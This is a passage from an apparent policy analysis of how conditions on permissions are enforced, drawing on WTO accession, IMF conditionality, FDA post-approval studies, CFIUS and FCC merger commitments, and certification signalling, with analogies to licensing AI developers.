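We can't tell from one case whether demanding terms usually lead to reform. Tang and Wei looked for a wider pattern in economic growth, using data on developing countries from 1981 to 2003. They compared how growth changed in countries that joined the GATT or WTO between 1990 and 2001 with how it changed in countries that did not join in those years.

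An old GATT rule allows a useful comparison between countries that had to negotiate their entry and countries that didn't. Until the end of 1994, a former colony of a GATT member could join by sending a notification, with its former ruler as sponsor. Existing members couldn't block it, so they had no chance to make demands. Eighteen countries joined this way between 1990 and 1994.

| After joining | Countries that had to negotiate | Countries that joined by notification |
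|---|---|---|
| Grew faster than before | 18 of 25 | 8 of 17 |
| Invested a larger share of output than before | 13 of 22 | 6 of 16 |
| Estimated rise in the investment ratio by the third year | 18% | 3%, not statistically significant |

Growth rose significantly only in the countries that had to negotiate. The increase lasted about five years, and Tang and Wei estimate that it left those countries' economies permanently 20 per cent larger.

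Governments that apply to join may be planning reforms that would raise growth anyway. Tang and Wei tested for this using the long gap between application and entry. Growth picked up for a few years after a country applied, then faded, and rose again around the time the country joined. A separate statistical correction for the kinds of country that become members also changed the results little.

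The size of the effect is still open to doubt. Fourteen of the 25 countries that negotiated were former communist or reforming socialist economies, and eight of those later joined the EU. Those eight were changing their laws to qualify for EU membership in the same years, and Tang and Wei admit that it is difficult to separate the two influences. They found a smaller increase in growth in the other countries for two years after joining the WTO. Growth also began to rise in the year before accession, when no tribunal could yet enforce the countries' commitments. Some of the gain must therefore have come from reforms that countries made in order to join, or from investors who expected them to join.

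Tang and Wei also counted the commitments of 15 countries that joined the WTO after 1995. China had 147, and the median was 27. Countries with more commitments tended to grow faster, even when China was left out, and the benefit was greatest where regulation and the rule of law were poor. These results suggest that demanding terms helped countries, but they don't show how many of the terms countries met. Tang and Wei looked for data on this and concluded, after talking to WTO staff, that no suitable source existed.

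Allee and Scalera (2012), in *The Divergent Effects of Joining International Organizations*, make a similar argument about trade. Some governments joined within days and changed nothing, while others took more than a decade and had to open their markets substantially. Allee and Scalera argue that the second group should benefit more, because membership increases trade mainly through the changes a country makes to join. If so, a demanding condition can benefit the applicant as well as the members who impose it. But that depends on the condition being useful, as lower trade barriers often are. Translating thousands of regulations into English probably does much less for growth.

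### Who faces the demands, and who stays out

Krzysztof Pelc, in *Why Do Some Countries Get Better WTO Accession Terms Than Others?* (2011), found that existing members tended to give the poorest applicants easier terms than they gave middle-income ones. Middle-income countries may also have more room to grow and better-trained officials to carry out reforms. If they do well after joining, the reason may be these advantages rather than the tougher terms.

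Davis and Wilf (2017), in *Joining the Club*, argue that political ties explain who joined the GATT and WTO better than expected gains from trade do. The rules leave members so much discretion that they can recruit countries they want as allies. A friendly country may get easier terms as well as more aid and investment, so simply comparing strict and lenient accessions could overstate or understate the effect of strict terms.

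Countries that give up cause a further problem. Vanuatu, a Pacific island state of about 200,000 people at the time, applied to join the WTO in 1995. By 2001 it had negotiated a full set of terms, which ministers were due to approve at the WTO's Doha conference that November. Shortly before the conference, its government asked to suspend the process. Demands to open services such as retailing and telecommunications had met strong opposition at home, and the country exported so little that membership offered few immediate gains. Vanuatu later resumed the talks and joined in August 2012.

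A study of compliance among new members in 2005 would have missed Vanuatu, which had not joined and so had made no promises to break. A high compliance rate, whether among members or licensed developers, can hide the applicants that stayed out. Vanuatu's delay did very little harm to the other members, but a developer that stays out of a licensing regime may still have a dangerous model.

### How the IMF enforces its conditions

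The IMF lends to governments that are running out of foreign currency. It pays in instalments, usually over one to three years, and reviews the borrower's progress before most of them. Some loan conditions are numerical, such as a ceiling on government borrowing. Others, known as structural conditions, require changes to laws or institutions, such as a new system for supervising banks. A government may have to carry out some of these before it receives any money. If it misses any other condition, the IMF's board can hold back the next instalment or grant a waiver and pay anyway.

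Structural conditions multiplied in the 1990s. Indonesia's programme during the Asian financial crisis eventually contained more than a hundred. One condition, agreed in January 1998, required the government to end a clove monopoly controlled by President Suharto's son. Critics questioned its relevance to a currency crisis. The IMF's defenders could answer that investors were fleeing partly because of corruption around the president, but with so many conditions it was hard to tell which ones mattered.

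The board tried to restrain this in September 2002 with new *Guidelines on Conditionality*. Under these guidelines, conditions should normally be critical to achieving the programme's goals or to monitoring it, and should be within the government's control. This comes close to banning unrelated extra conditions, although the IMF's own staff and board decide what counts as critical.

The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office found in *Structural Conditionality in IMF-Supported Programs* (2007) that governments complied with 54 per cent of the structural conditions in programmes from 1995 to 2004. The average programme had about 17 such conditions a year. The new guidelines had not reduced that number, although more of the conditions now concerned the IMF's main subjects, such as taxation and public spending. The evaluation covered only about two years of lending under the guidelines, so it may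 have come too early to measure their full effect.

Compliance was also only weakly related to whether a country later reformed the area in question. Many conditions required only a plan or a draft law, which a government could deliver without changing much. In 2009 the IMF abolished the strictest type of structural condition, so missing a structural condition no longer required a formal waiver. The board now judges structural reforms in its general review of the programme.

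### Does adding conditions make programmes fail?

Bernhard Reinsberg, Thomas Stubbs and Alexander Kentikelenis (2022) argue in *Unimplementable by design?* that the IMF's own demands cause some of the failures. They found that programmes with more conditions were more likely to break down. A finance ministry has a limited number of officials who can draft laws and negotiate with other departments, and each additional reform gives another group a reason to oppose the programme. One missed condition can also put a whole instalment at risk. This weakens marginal deterrence, because a government that expects to miss one condition has less reason to try to meet the others.

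Countries in deeper trouble tend to get more conditions, which makes it hard to tell whether the number of conditions affects a programme's success. A programme with 30 conditions may fail because the government was already close to collapse, in which case it would have failed with fewer conditions too.

*What Explains the Success or Failure of Structural Adjustment Programmes?* (Dollar and Svensson, 2000) puts much more weight on domestic politics. It analyses more than 200 reform programmes supported by the World Bank, the IMF's sister institution, which also lends in return for policy changes. Programmes were more likely to succeed under elected governments and in politically stable countries, and less likely under long-serving leaders. After allowing for the Bank's tendency to put more effort into difficult cases, Dollar and Svensson found that nothing under its control seemed to affect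 success, including the number of conditions and the staff time spent on preparation and supervision.

Their evidence comes from the World Bank, but Anna Ivanova and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about the IMF in *What Determines the Implementation of IMF-Supported Programs?* (2003). They examined 170 programmes approved between 1992 and 1998. Programmes were more likely to fail where there were powerful special interests in parliament or divided governments, and the IMF's own efforts made no clear difference.

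These studies disagree about whether extra conditions do harm, but none found that they make governments carry out more of a programme. If Dollar and Svensson are right, a lender would do better to choose its borrowers carefully than to add conditions. A licensor has less freedom to choose. It can refuse a careless developer and license a more careful one, but it can't expect the first to stop building models as a result.

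Tang and Wei found that countries that made more promises to the WTO grew faster. This is compatible with the earlier result, because growth is not the same as compliance. A country that kept half of 60 useful promises could still reform more than one that kept all of 20. The difference in rewards may also matter, because WTO membership lasts indefinitely while an IMF loan ends.

### A tribunal or the next instalment

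Withholding money works quickly. The IMF can do it by a board decision, without a complainant or a hearing, and a government short of dollars feels the effect at once. But the IMF loses this leverage after the final payment, or earlier if the government finds another lender. The economist Paul Collier wrote in 1997 that Kenya had promised the World Bank the same agricultural reform four times in 15 years in return for aid, and reversed it each time after the money arrived. A lender may also be reluctant to stop a loan, since doing so can deepen the crisis the loan was meant to end.

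A WTO member remains bound by its promises after it gets what it wanted. China lost the first case more than ten years after it joined, when it was already one of the world's largest exporters. Tang and Wei suggest this permanence may explain why they found growth after WTO accession, while earlier research by Robert Barro and Jong-Wha Lee found none from IMF programmes. They offer this only as a conjecture, and the countries and reforms differ too much for a clean comparison.

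Tribunals can rule only when a government brings a case, and governments do so when their exporters are losing money. Promises with commercial value to other countries are therefore more likely to be enforced than promises that mainly benefit a country's own citizens. The WTO's tribunal has also lost much of its force since December 2019, when the United States' blocking of appointments left the Appellate Body with too few judges to hear new appeals. A government that loses before a panel can now keep the ruling from taking legal effect by filing an appeal that can't be heard. China, the EU and Japan have agreed to use a substitute appeals process among themselves, but the United States has not joined it.

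An AI licensor can act as quickly as the IMF and, like the WTO, keeps its leverage after entry. But no outside judge decides whether the licence holder has kept its promises unless the law provides for one. Anthropic's commitments of June 2026 had no such judge, because the Commerce Department kept that decision for itself.

An outside judge can protect the party that made the promise as well as the one that received it. Yellow phosphorus, the ninth raw material in the first case against China, was on the list of 84 products. China's 20 per cent duty on it was within the ceiling, so the panel let the duty stand.

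## What happened to conditions attached to drug approvals and company takeovers?

Drug approvals and company takeovers are a closer comparison for AI licensing than joining the WTO is, because a company needs permission from an agency that can set conditions for that company alone. US agencies have attached conditions to drug approvals, foreign takeovers and media mergers for decades. Companies usually accepted the conditions, since refusing meant losing the product or the deal, but were slower to carry them out. The agencies rarely withdrew permission once patients or customers depended on it.

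### Approval before the evidence is complete

The FDA normally approves a drug once trials show that it helps patients. Since 1992 it has also offered a faster route for serious diseases, called accelerated approval, which lets a company rely on a surrogate endpoint. This is a measurement, such as tumour size on a scan, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to find out whether the benefit exists. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* notes that the early trials often have few patients and no control group, and that a good surrogate result may not mean that patients live longer or feel better.

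The duty to run a confirmatory trial is a stated criterion because it applies to every drug on the faster route. The trial's design and deadline vary by drug, and officials settle them with the applicant during the review, after the company has already spent most of the money. These specific requirements come late and bind a single applicant, although officials can usually trace them to the published standard.

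For most other drugs, the FDA long relied on "commitments", studies that a company agreed in writing to carry out after approval. If the company didn't do them, the agency could do little except take the drug off the market. In 2007, three years after Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx because it raised the risk of heart attacks, Congress gave the FDA the power to require a study when it has a safety concern. The FDA can fine a company that fails to do the study up to $250,000 for a violation, and up to $10 million in total if the violation continues. In the terms of the worked example, Congress attached a separate fine to the condition.

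### How many studies companies finished

In *The Fate of FDA Postapproval Studies*, Woloshin, Schwartz and colleagues (2017) followed 614 studies that the FDA had required for new drugs in 2009 and 2010, early in the new system, according to MedShadow's *Required Postmarketing Studies For New Drugs*. Five to six years later, companies had completed 54 per cent and had not started 20 per cent. Another 25 per cent were delayed or still running, according to the medical blog gutsandgrowth's *FDA Postapproval Studies* (2017).

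Some of the unfinished studies were on schedule, so the 46 per cent figure doesn't mean that companies broke that share of the requirements. A study that follows patients for ten years can't finish in six. The studies that never began are harder to excuse. The FDA said in a statement quoted by Reuters (2017) that new science or changes in medical care can make a study impractical or unnecessary. That is sometimes true, but the agency had dropped some requirements without giving a reason, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it had made a sensible decision or done the company a favour.

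The FDA can easily find out that a study is late, because companies must report their progress every year, but it seldom punished companies for delays. RAPS, a professional society for people who work in medicines regulation, searched the agency's warning letters since 2012 and found only one about a required study, sent to Merck Sharp & Dohme for missing deadlines for a study of two diabetes drugs. A high chance of being caught deters companies very little when a penalty is so unlikely. Woloshin and colleagues nevertheless thought the FDA's oversight had improved since the 2007 law.

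A completion rate of 54 per cent looks better when compared with what companies do without a condition. *Study Finds Few Voluntary Postapproval Trials for First Approved Indication* (Mezher, 2019) reports research showing that drug makers rarely run further trials of an approved use unless the FDA has required them or secured a commitment. The comparison is rough because the FDA also orders studies of side effects and doses, as *Many Drug Companies Fail to Conduct Timely Safety Checks on Medicines* (Emery, 2017) notes. Still, the requirements probably led to many studies that companies would not otherwise have run.

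Confirmatory trials have a similar record. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* reports that nearly half of the drug uses granted accelerated approval between 1992 and 2020 had no completed confirmatory trial, though some of those approvals were recent. In *Postapproval studies of drugs initially approved by the FDA*, Pease, Krumholz and colleagues (2017) reviewed later research on drugs that the FDA had approved on limited evidence. Brennan (2017), in *FDA Drug Approvals on Limited Evidence*, reports that they found "noticeable variability" in how much companies had studied the drugs and warned that good evidence doesn't necessarily accumulate by itself.

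### Makena

In February 2011 the FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, a hormone injection meant to prevent premature birth in women who had already had one. In a trial of 463 women, 37 per cent of those on the drug gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55 per cent of those on a placebo. Early birth was a surrogate endpoint, so the FDA required a larger trial, which had already begun, to find out whether the babies were healthier.

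The approval made that trial harder to complete. Once American doctors could prescribe Makena, few of their patients would accept a one-in-three chance of getting a placebo. The researchers recruited most of the women abroad, mainly in Russia and Ukraine, and did not have results until March 2019. Among about 1,700 women, 11.0 per cent of those on Makena gave birth before 35 weeks, compared with 11.5 per cent of those on the placebo, and babies in the Makena group were no healthier than those in the placebo group.

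The FDA's outside advisers voted narrowly for withdrawal in October 2019, and its drug centre proposed it too a year later. The manufacturer, Covis, used its right to a hearing, held in October 2022. Covis argued that the women in the trial had been at lower risk than the Americans who used the drug, so the result might not apply to them. Some doctors also didn't want to lose the only approved treatment for a problem that particularly affects Black women. This time the advisers voted 14 to 1 for withdrawal, and the FDA ended the approval on 6 April 2023.

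Makena stayed on the market for four years after the trial failed. Its makers had run the trial that the FDA required, so the agency was withdrawing the drug because of the result rather than a breach. Covis, which sold the drug, also had a financial reason to contest the decision, because it could keep selling Makena during the dispute. A licensor could face the same problem if an AI developer runs a required safety test after release and finds that the model is dangerous.

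### Starting the trial before the approval

Congress changed the rules for accelerated approval in December 2022, while the Makena decision was pending. The FDA may now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves a drug. It must set the terms of the trial by the date of approval, and the company must report progress about every six months. Congress also replaced the formal hearing with a faster procedure, in which the company gets written reasons, a meeting with senior officials and an appeal.

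The timing matters because a company loses sales while it waits for approval. After approval, it can go on selling however slowly it recruits patients. In March 2024 the FDA declined to approve odronextamab, a lymphoma drug made by Regeneron. According to the company, the only obstacle was that its confirmatory trials had not enrolled enough patients. Regeneron enrolled more patients and applied again for one type of lymphoma. (The FDA turned it down once more in July 2025, this time because of problems at a contractor's factory.)

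The power to require that trials start early would have made little difference to Makena, whose trial was already under way at approval and still took eight more years. The faster withdrawal procedure might have helped more. The FDA first used it on Pepaxto, a blood cancer drug, and took about seven months, from July 2023 to February 2024. But that was an easy case, because the manufacturer had stopped selling the drug in the United States in 2021.

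It is too early to tell whether the reform has made companies finish more trials. Two studies from 2025, *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* and *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval*, followed cancer drugs until August 2024 but included only those approved by the end of 2022. The first also left out drugs still waiting for a final decision, which are the most likely to have neglected trials.

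Even a suspension can be hard to maintain. On 18 July 2025 the FDA asked Sarepta Therapeutics to stop shipping Elevidys, a gene therapy for a fatal muscle disease, after two teenage boys died of liver failure. Sarepta refused at first but agreed three days later. Families and some doctors objected to the pause. On 28 July the FDA said Sarepta could resume shipments to patients who could still walk, because it had not linked any deaths in that group to the treatment.

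### Yearly renewal in the European Union

The EU has granted "conditional marketing authorisations" since 2006. Like American accelerated approvals, they let a company sell a drug while it collects more evidence. But they lapse after a year unless officials renew them, whereas an accelerated approval continues until the FDA acts to end it. To get a renewal, the company has to apply and show how it is meeting its obligations.

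In its first ten years of granting conditional drug authorisations, the EU gave 30 and revoked none. Eleven became ordinary approvals, companies withdrew two drugs for commercial reasons, and the other 17 were still conditional. This could mean regulators chose well and the drugs worked, or that officials renewed authorisations to avoid an argument.

Translarna, a treatment for the same muscle disease as Elevidys, got a conditional authorisation in 2014, but later trials didn't confirm that it worked. In September 2023 the EU's medical experts recommended against renewal. The company asked them to reconsider, patient groups campaigned to keep the drug, and the European Commission sent the case back for further review. The Commission refused renewal in March 2025, 18 months after the first recommendation. Yearly renewal ensures that regulators regularly review whether a drug should stay on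 the market, but it doesn't make it much easier to take a drug away from children who have few alternatives.

### Security agreements for foreign takeovers

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which the Treasury chairs, examines foreign purchases of American businesses for risks to national security. Most companies notify it voluntarily, because it can otherwise investigate a deal after the deal closes. The committee has 45 days for a first review and up to 45 more for an investigation. If it finds a risk, it can negotiate a security agreement with the companies or, if no agreement would be enough, refer the deal to the president, who may prohibit it.

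The published criteria give companies only a rough idea of what to expect. The law lists ten factors, such as defence production and critical technology, and allows any others that the president or the committee considers appropriate. The terms CFIUS set in 2025 included requirements to keep certain facilities and equipment in the United States, keep computer networks separate, or appoint a security officer approved by the government. Each agreement is tailored to one deal, and the companies learn its terms after they have agreed on a price. A term applies the published standard if it addresses a risk created by the takeover, and is otherwise an extra condition.

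CFIUS cleared 15 of the deals notified in 2025 after reaching security agreements. Companies withdrew 61 notices, mostly to gain time to consider the committee's terms, and refiled 51. They abandoned seven deals because the committee could find no terms that would remove the risk, or because they didn't accept the terms it proposed. The committee doesn't say how many were abandoned for each reason. It also can't count the foreign buyers who never made an offer because they expected difficult terms.

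At the end of 2025 the committee was monitoring 234 agreements and conditions, down from 242 a year earlier, according to Pillsbury. Officials made 40 site visits during the year, about half as many as in 2024. At that rate, visiting every company once would take nearly six years. But companies must also report suspected breaches themselves, and many have to pay for outside auditors.

Officials found breaches in 2025, but CFIUS does not say how many, only that many do not lead to a penalty. It disclosed no fines for the year, compared with five in 2024, according to a guide by the law firm Wiley, *CFIUS 2024 Annual Report* (2025). Pillsbury cautions that this doesn't prove there were none. Without the number of breaches, it is impossible to work out how well companies comply. CFIUS may have good reason to be lenient, because it relies on companies to report their own breaches and heavy fines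 would discourage them from doing so.

The clearest case of enforcement involves T-Mobile, a mobile phone company majority-owned by Germany's Deutsche Telekom. It signed a security agreement in 2018 to merge with its rival Sprint. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) found that between August 2020 and June 2021 T-Mobile failed to prevent unauthorised access to sensitive data and failed to report some incidents promptly. CFIUS fined the company $60 million and disclosed the penalty in August 2024. T-Mobile blamed technical problems during the merger. It said the data came from a small number of law enforcement requests and never left the law enforcement community, and that it had reported the problem "in a timely manner" (Insurance Journal's *T-Mobile Fined $60 Million Over Unauthorized Data Access* (2024)).

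The fine was by far the largest that the committee had disclosed, and the first for which it named the company, as the law firm Hunton notes. But it came three years after the breach and was about 0.2 per cent of the merger's $26 billion price. The committee could in theory have reopened the deal, because a company that seriously violates its agreement loses the protection of the committee's clearance. By 2021, however, T-Mobile was moving Sprint's customers onto its own network, and separating the two companies would have disrupted service for millions of people.

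The committee has since issued more penalties and can now impose larger ones. Willkie (2024), citing the Treasury, reported that the committee issued three times more penalties in 2023 and the first part of 2024 than in the nearly 50 years before. In late 2024 the Treasury raised the maximum penalty from $250,000 to $5 million per violation, or in some cases the full value of the deal, according to White & Case's *CFIUS 2024 Annual Report key takeaways*.

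The White House also changed its policy on agreements in February 2025. According to A&O Shearman, it now prefers "concrete actions that companies can complete within a specific time" to open-ended obligations. Such terms are easier to check, and a company can be surer of what it will have to do. They suit a one-off risk, such as a sensitive database that the seller can delete, but not a risk that lasts as long as the foreign ownership.

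### The golden share in U.S. Steel

The security agreement for U.S. Steel gave the government a say in how the company runs its business, while most such agreements restrict who can see or control something. President Joe Biden blocked the company's $14.9 billion sale to Japan's Nippon Steel in January 2025. President Trump ordered a new review and let the sale go ahead in June, after Nippon Steel had promised to invest about $11 billion by 2028 and given the government a "golden share", a single share that pays no dividend but carries special powers.

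The golden share lets the president appoint one director and veto certain decisions. U.S. Steel needs consent to reduce the promised investment, change its name, move its headquarters from Pittsburgh, send production or jobs abroad, or close plants before agreed dates. Trump holds the veto personally while he is president, after which it passes to the Treasury and Commerce departments.

Some of these terms clearly follow from the published criteria, which begin with domestic production for national defence, because building warships requires steel plants. The terms on the company's name and the city where its executives work have very little to do with security, so they look like unrelated conditions. Nippon Steel accepted all the terms. It had been trying to buy U.S. Steel since 2023 and would have owed it $565 million if the deal had collapsed.

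In September 2025 U.S. Steel told workers at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, that it would stop processing steel there but keep paying them. According to press reports, Commerce Secretary Lutnick told the company's chief executive that Trump would use the veto. The company reversed its decision within weeks.

A veto of this kind avoids the problems of detecting and punishing violations, because the company must ask before it acts. The government needed no inspection, fine or court case in Granite City. But the veto also lets officials decide whether a company should run a plant it considers unprofitable, and it isn't obvious that national security depends on that plant. A government with a golden share in an AI developer could similarly block a dangerous release, but the developer would have to trust every future holder of the share to use it only for that purpose.

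### "Voluntary" commitments to the FCC

When a merger transfers a broadcasting licence, the companies need the consent of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). The FCC may consent only if the transfer serves "the public interest, convenience, and necessity", and the companies have to prove the benefits. If the FCC isn't satisfied, it must order a hearing, which can last longer than the financing for the deal. The broadcaster TEGNA lost its buyer in 2023 after such an order. Companies therefore have a strong incentive to offer "voluntary" commitments.

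The cable company Comcast accepted a long list of conditions in January 2011 to take over NBC Universal. The FCC feared that Comcast would push households that wanted only internet access into buying cable television too, so it required the company to offer internet access on its own for three years, at a speed of at least 6 megabits per second and for no more than $49.95 a month. Comcast also had to advertise this service and list it as prominently as its packages.

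Comcast launched the service on time, in February 2011, but didn't promote it fully. According to the FCC's *Comcast Corporation* (2012), some printed price lists left the service out until April, and existing customers had trouble finding it on the company's website. Comcast argued that the duty to include the service on "product lists" covered only the lists on its call centre screens, but the FCC disagreed. The FCC had opened its investigation within weeks of the launch after a tip, according to Fox Business' *Comcast to Shell Out $800K to Resolve FCC Probe*.

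The two sides settled in June 2012. Comcast paid $800,000, which the settlement called a "voluntary contribution", and agreed to offer the service for a fourth year. This was the first time the FCC had extended a merger condition in a settlement, according to Next TV's *Comcast Settles NBCU Deal Complaint*. The payment was trivial for a company that took in more than $55 billion in 2011. The extra year was probably a better deterrent, because it made Comcast do more of what it had been reluctant to do.

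This condition worked fairly well. It set a price, a speed and an end date, and any customer could find out whether Comcast was offering the service. The company evaded only the vaguer requirement to market it.

### Skydance and Paramount

In 2024 Skydance, a film company led by David Ellison, asked the FCC to approve its $8 billion purchase of Paramount, which owns the CBS television network. The FCC's *Applications for Consent to the Transfer of Control of Paramount Global* (2025) reports that in December the Center for American Rights, a law firm that accused CBS News of bias against Republicans, urged the FCC to attach conditions about bias and hiring. The two companies replied in January that any condition about viewpoints would amount to an attack on the First Amendment. Later that month the Center suggested, among other things, an independent ombudsman.

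On 22 July 2025 Skydance promised the FCC much of what the Center had asked for. It committed to programming with a range of political viewpoints and to fair, unbiased reporting. It would have an ombudsman examine complaints of bias for at least two years and would run no diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes. Brendan Carr, the FCC's chairman, said on 24 July that these promises would be part of "the mix" in judging the deal, according to Communications Daily's *Gomez* (2025). The commission approved the deal the same day. Earlier that month Paramount had agreed to pay $16 million to settle a lawsuit that President Trump had brought over a CBS interview, as Engadget's *FCC approves Skydance's $8 billion Paramount acquisition* notes.

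Carr defended the commitments by arguing that Americans no longer trusted the national news media. In a statement released by the FCC (2025), he said CBS could "operate in the public interest" and begin to earn that trust back if Skydance kept its word. The commission could also cite its earlier finding that a similar arrangement had been effective in preventing editorial bias at NBC under Comcast. The commission's legal test is broad enough that a chairman who believes biased news harms the public can plausibly count a promise of balance as a benefit.

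Anna Gomez, the only commissioner to vote against the deal, accused the FCC of using its power to pressure Paramount into settling a private lawsuit. Gomez (2025), in *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez*, also objected that the commission was imposing "never-before-seen controls over newsroom decisions" in violation of the First Amendment. The FCC said in its order that the lawsuit was unrelated to its review. Whether or not the FCC played any part in the settlement, the companies appear to have made their commitments to win approval. In January they had called viewpoint conditions unconstitutional, and they made the commitments two days before the vote. Ellison may have wanted to change CBS News anyway, but that wouldn't explain why he promised the changes to a regulator.

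The order treats two similar conditions differently. Hollywood unions had asked the FCC to require a minimum amount of programmes made by their members, and the commission said the First Amendment and its own statute prevented this. Yet it accepted Skydance's promise about political balance, which also concerns what a network broadcasts. The FCC would have had to impose the first condition, while Skydance offered the second, but that difference matters only if Skydance was free to refuse.

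It is also unclear what would happen if Skydance broke its promises. The order calls them "firm and definite" and makes its findings subject to them, but a footnote says the approval is not conditional. Paramount quickly kept the promise that anyone could check, naming an ombudsman in September 2025. But nobody has defined how many viewpoints are enough, and the ombudsman reports to the company's own president. This vagueness leaves the company unsure what will satisfy officials, and lets officials complain about almost any broadcast when the company next needs their approval.

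### Timing, monitoring and the cost of revocation

| | Drug approvals | Foreign takeovers | Media mergers |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the company must act | Mostly after approval, but since 2022 sometimes before it | Mostly after the deal closes, often for years | Mostly after the deal closes, often for a fixed period |
| How officials learn of a breach | Yearly progress reports | Site visits, auditors, the company's own reports | Tips and complaints |
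| Example of enforcement | One warning letter found since 2012 | $60 million fine for T-Mobile | $800,000 and an extra year for Comcast |
| What revocation would involve | Taking a treatment from patients | Splitting up a merged company | Splitting up a merged company, perhaps closing stations |

The agencies had the most influence just before they gave permission. Regeneron recruited patients when the FDA made approval depend on it, and Skydance reversed its position in time for the vote. Once companies had permission, they had less reason to hurry. U.S. Steel is an exception because, under the golden share, it still needs the government's consent for major decisions.

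Better monitoring helped only when officials were willing to act on what they learned. The FDA knew more about late studies than CFIUS could learn about compliance from 40 site visits, but it seldom punished anyone for the delays. The FCC relied on a tip, yet it was investigating Comcast within weeks. A specific condition that customers can check may therefore be more useful than a detailed report that nobody acts on.

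Revocation was difficult in all three fields because most of the harm would have fallen on people who had broken no promises, such as pregnant women and T-Mobile's customers. Companies know this and can reasonably doubt that an agency will carry out its largest threat, so much of the deterrence has to come from smaller penalties. Comcast's extra year is a useful model because it was proportionate to the breach and hurt no customers. An AI licensor could likewise respond to late incident reports by extending the reporting duty for another year.

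In some ways, withdrawing an AI model is easier than withdrawing a drug or undoing a merger. Most users of Fable 5 could switch to another model during its suspension, whereas a patient with a rare disease often has no other treatment. But withdrawal becomes harder as hospitals and companies build a model into their work. It becomes impossible once a developer has published the weights, because a licensor cannot delete the copies others have downloaded. The licensor would therefore have to make all its demands before release.

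## What do certificates and extra conditions signal?

If a licensor has to make its most important demands before a model's release, it must judge how careful a developer is before seeing how the developer behaves. A certificate or a costly condition can help, because careful and careless developers may respond to it differently. The developer also judges the licensor, since an unexpected demand could mean that officials have learned of a danger, distrust the developer, or want something from it.

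### When a certificate is informative

The economist Michael Spence (1973) showed in *Job Market Signaling* that employers can learn something from a degree even if the course taught nothing useful. Employers can't see in advance who will be good at a job. If capable people find studying easier, a long enough course is worth the effort for them but not for others, so employers can identify them by their degrees. If studying were equally hard for everyone, employers couldn't infer ability from a degree.

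The same reasoning applies to certificates for AI developers. Suppose half the developers are careful and half are careless, and customers can't tell which is which. Customers will pay a developer 300 more if they are sure it is careful, 150 more if they think it is equally likely to be careful or careless, and nothing more if it has no certificate.

| What the certificate requires | Cost to a careful developer | Cost to a careless developer | Who gets it |
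|---|---|---|---|
| Published test only | 50 | 100 | Both |
| Test and an outside check of security | 110 | 350 | Only the careful |
| Test and a flat fee of 280 | 330 | 380 | Neither |
| Test and all internal records of safety failures | 310 | 120 | Only the careless |

Careful and careless developers both take the published test, because the certificate is worth 150, which is more than it costs either of them. Customers therefore cannot use it to tell them apart. If the certificate also requires a security check, a careful developer pays only 60 more because its security is already good, while a careless one would have to spend 250 rebuilding its systems. This would bring the careless developer's total cost to 350, more than the certificate can ever be worth, so it drops out. Customers can then trust the certificate fully, and the careful developer earns 300 from it and spends 110.

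A flat fee of 280 deters both types of developer. A fee between 200 and 250 would still separate them, because the careless developer already pays more for the test, but it would leave the careful developer a gain of at most 50.

In the last row, the extra condition deters the careful developer instead of the careless one. A developer that looks hard for safety failures leaves because it has thousands of records to sort through, and many could embarrass it. A developer that never looks has almost nothing to hand over, so it stays and keeps its certificate for as long as customers trust it.

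Separating the two types is harder with a licence, because a licence is worth more than a good reputation. If the licence is worth 700, as in the earlier example, the careless developer will pay the 350 and stay. The licence then no longer shows who was careful to begin with, but the careless developer has had to rebuild its security, which may matter more.

### Environmental standards and website seals

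ISO 14001 is an international standard for how a company manages its effect on the environment. It requires the company to set goals, assign responsibility for them and review its progress, but it sets no limits on pollution. Outside auditors check the company's management system before they certify it.

*Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash, 2005), a study of about 3,700 American industrial facilities, found that joining ISO 14001 improved their compliance with government regulations. Well-run facilities may be keener to join, so Potoski and Prakash estimated how likely each facility was to do so and adjusted for this. The adjustment depends on the quality of their model of who joins, but the result suggests that the standard changed what facilities did as well as attracting well-run ones.

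The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme did much worse. The American trade association set it up in the late 1980s, after a leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members promised to follow codes on matters such as preventing pollution and preparing for emergencies. In the programme's early years, no outsider checked whether they did, and the association did not punish members that fell short.

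*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) followed about 3,600 facilities belonging to some 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Companies that polluted more than others in the same line of business were more likely to take part in the programme, and members then improved more slowly than non-members. *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) estimated that members' plants produced 15.9 per cent more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants outside the programme. The association required its members to take part, so some companies may have joined mainly for its lobbying and other services.

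Website seals also attracted a disproportionate share of untrustworthy applicants. TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy practices, let approved sites display its seal. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications and Search Results* (2011), Benjamin Edelman used independent tests for problems such as spam and unwanted software to compare certified and uncertified sites. He classed 5.4 per cent of the certified sites as untrustworthy, compared with 2.5 per cent of the others. Most certified sites were harmless, but visitors who trusted the seal would have been slightly worse off than those who ignored it.

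Edelman's explanation was that the seal was easy to get and most useful to sites that people had reason to doubt, since a well-known shop hardly needs one. BBBOnline, a rival seal with somewhat stricter requirements, did not have the same problem. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that TRUSTe had failed to carry out more than 1,000 of the yearly checks it had promised, and the company agreed to pay $200,000.

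Even when a certificate is demanding, its holders can differ greatly. Deepa Aravind and Petra Christmann (2011), in *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification*, studied how thoroughly ISO 14001-certified facilities applied the standard in their daily work. Those that applied it well had better environmental performance than those that applied it poorly. An auditor who visits on an agreed date can easily check that a procedure exists but may not find out whether anyone follows it.

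### Audits, penalties and who pays the auditor

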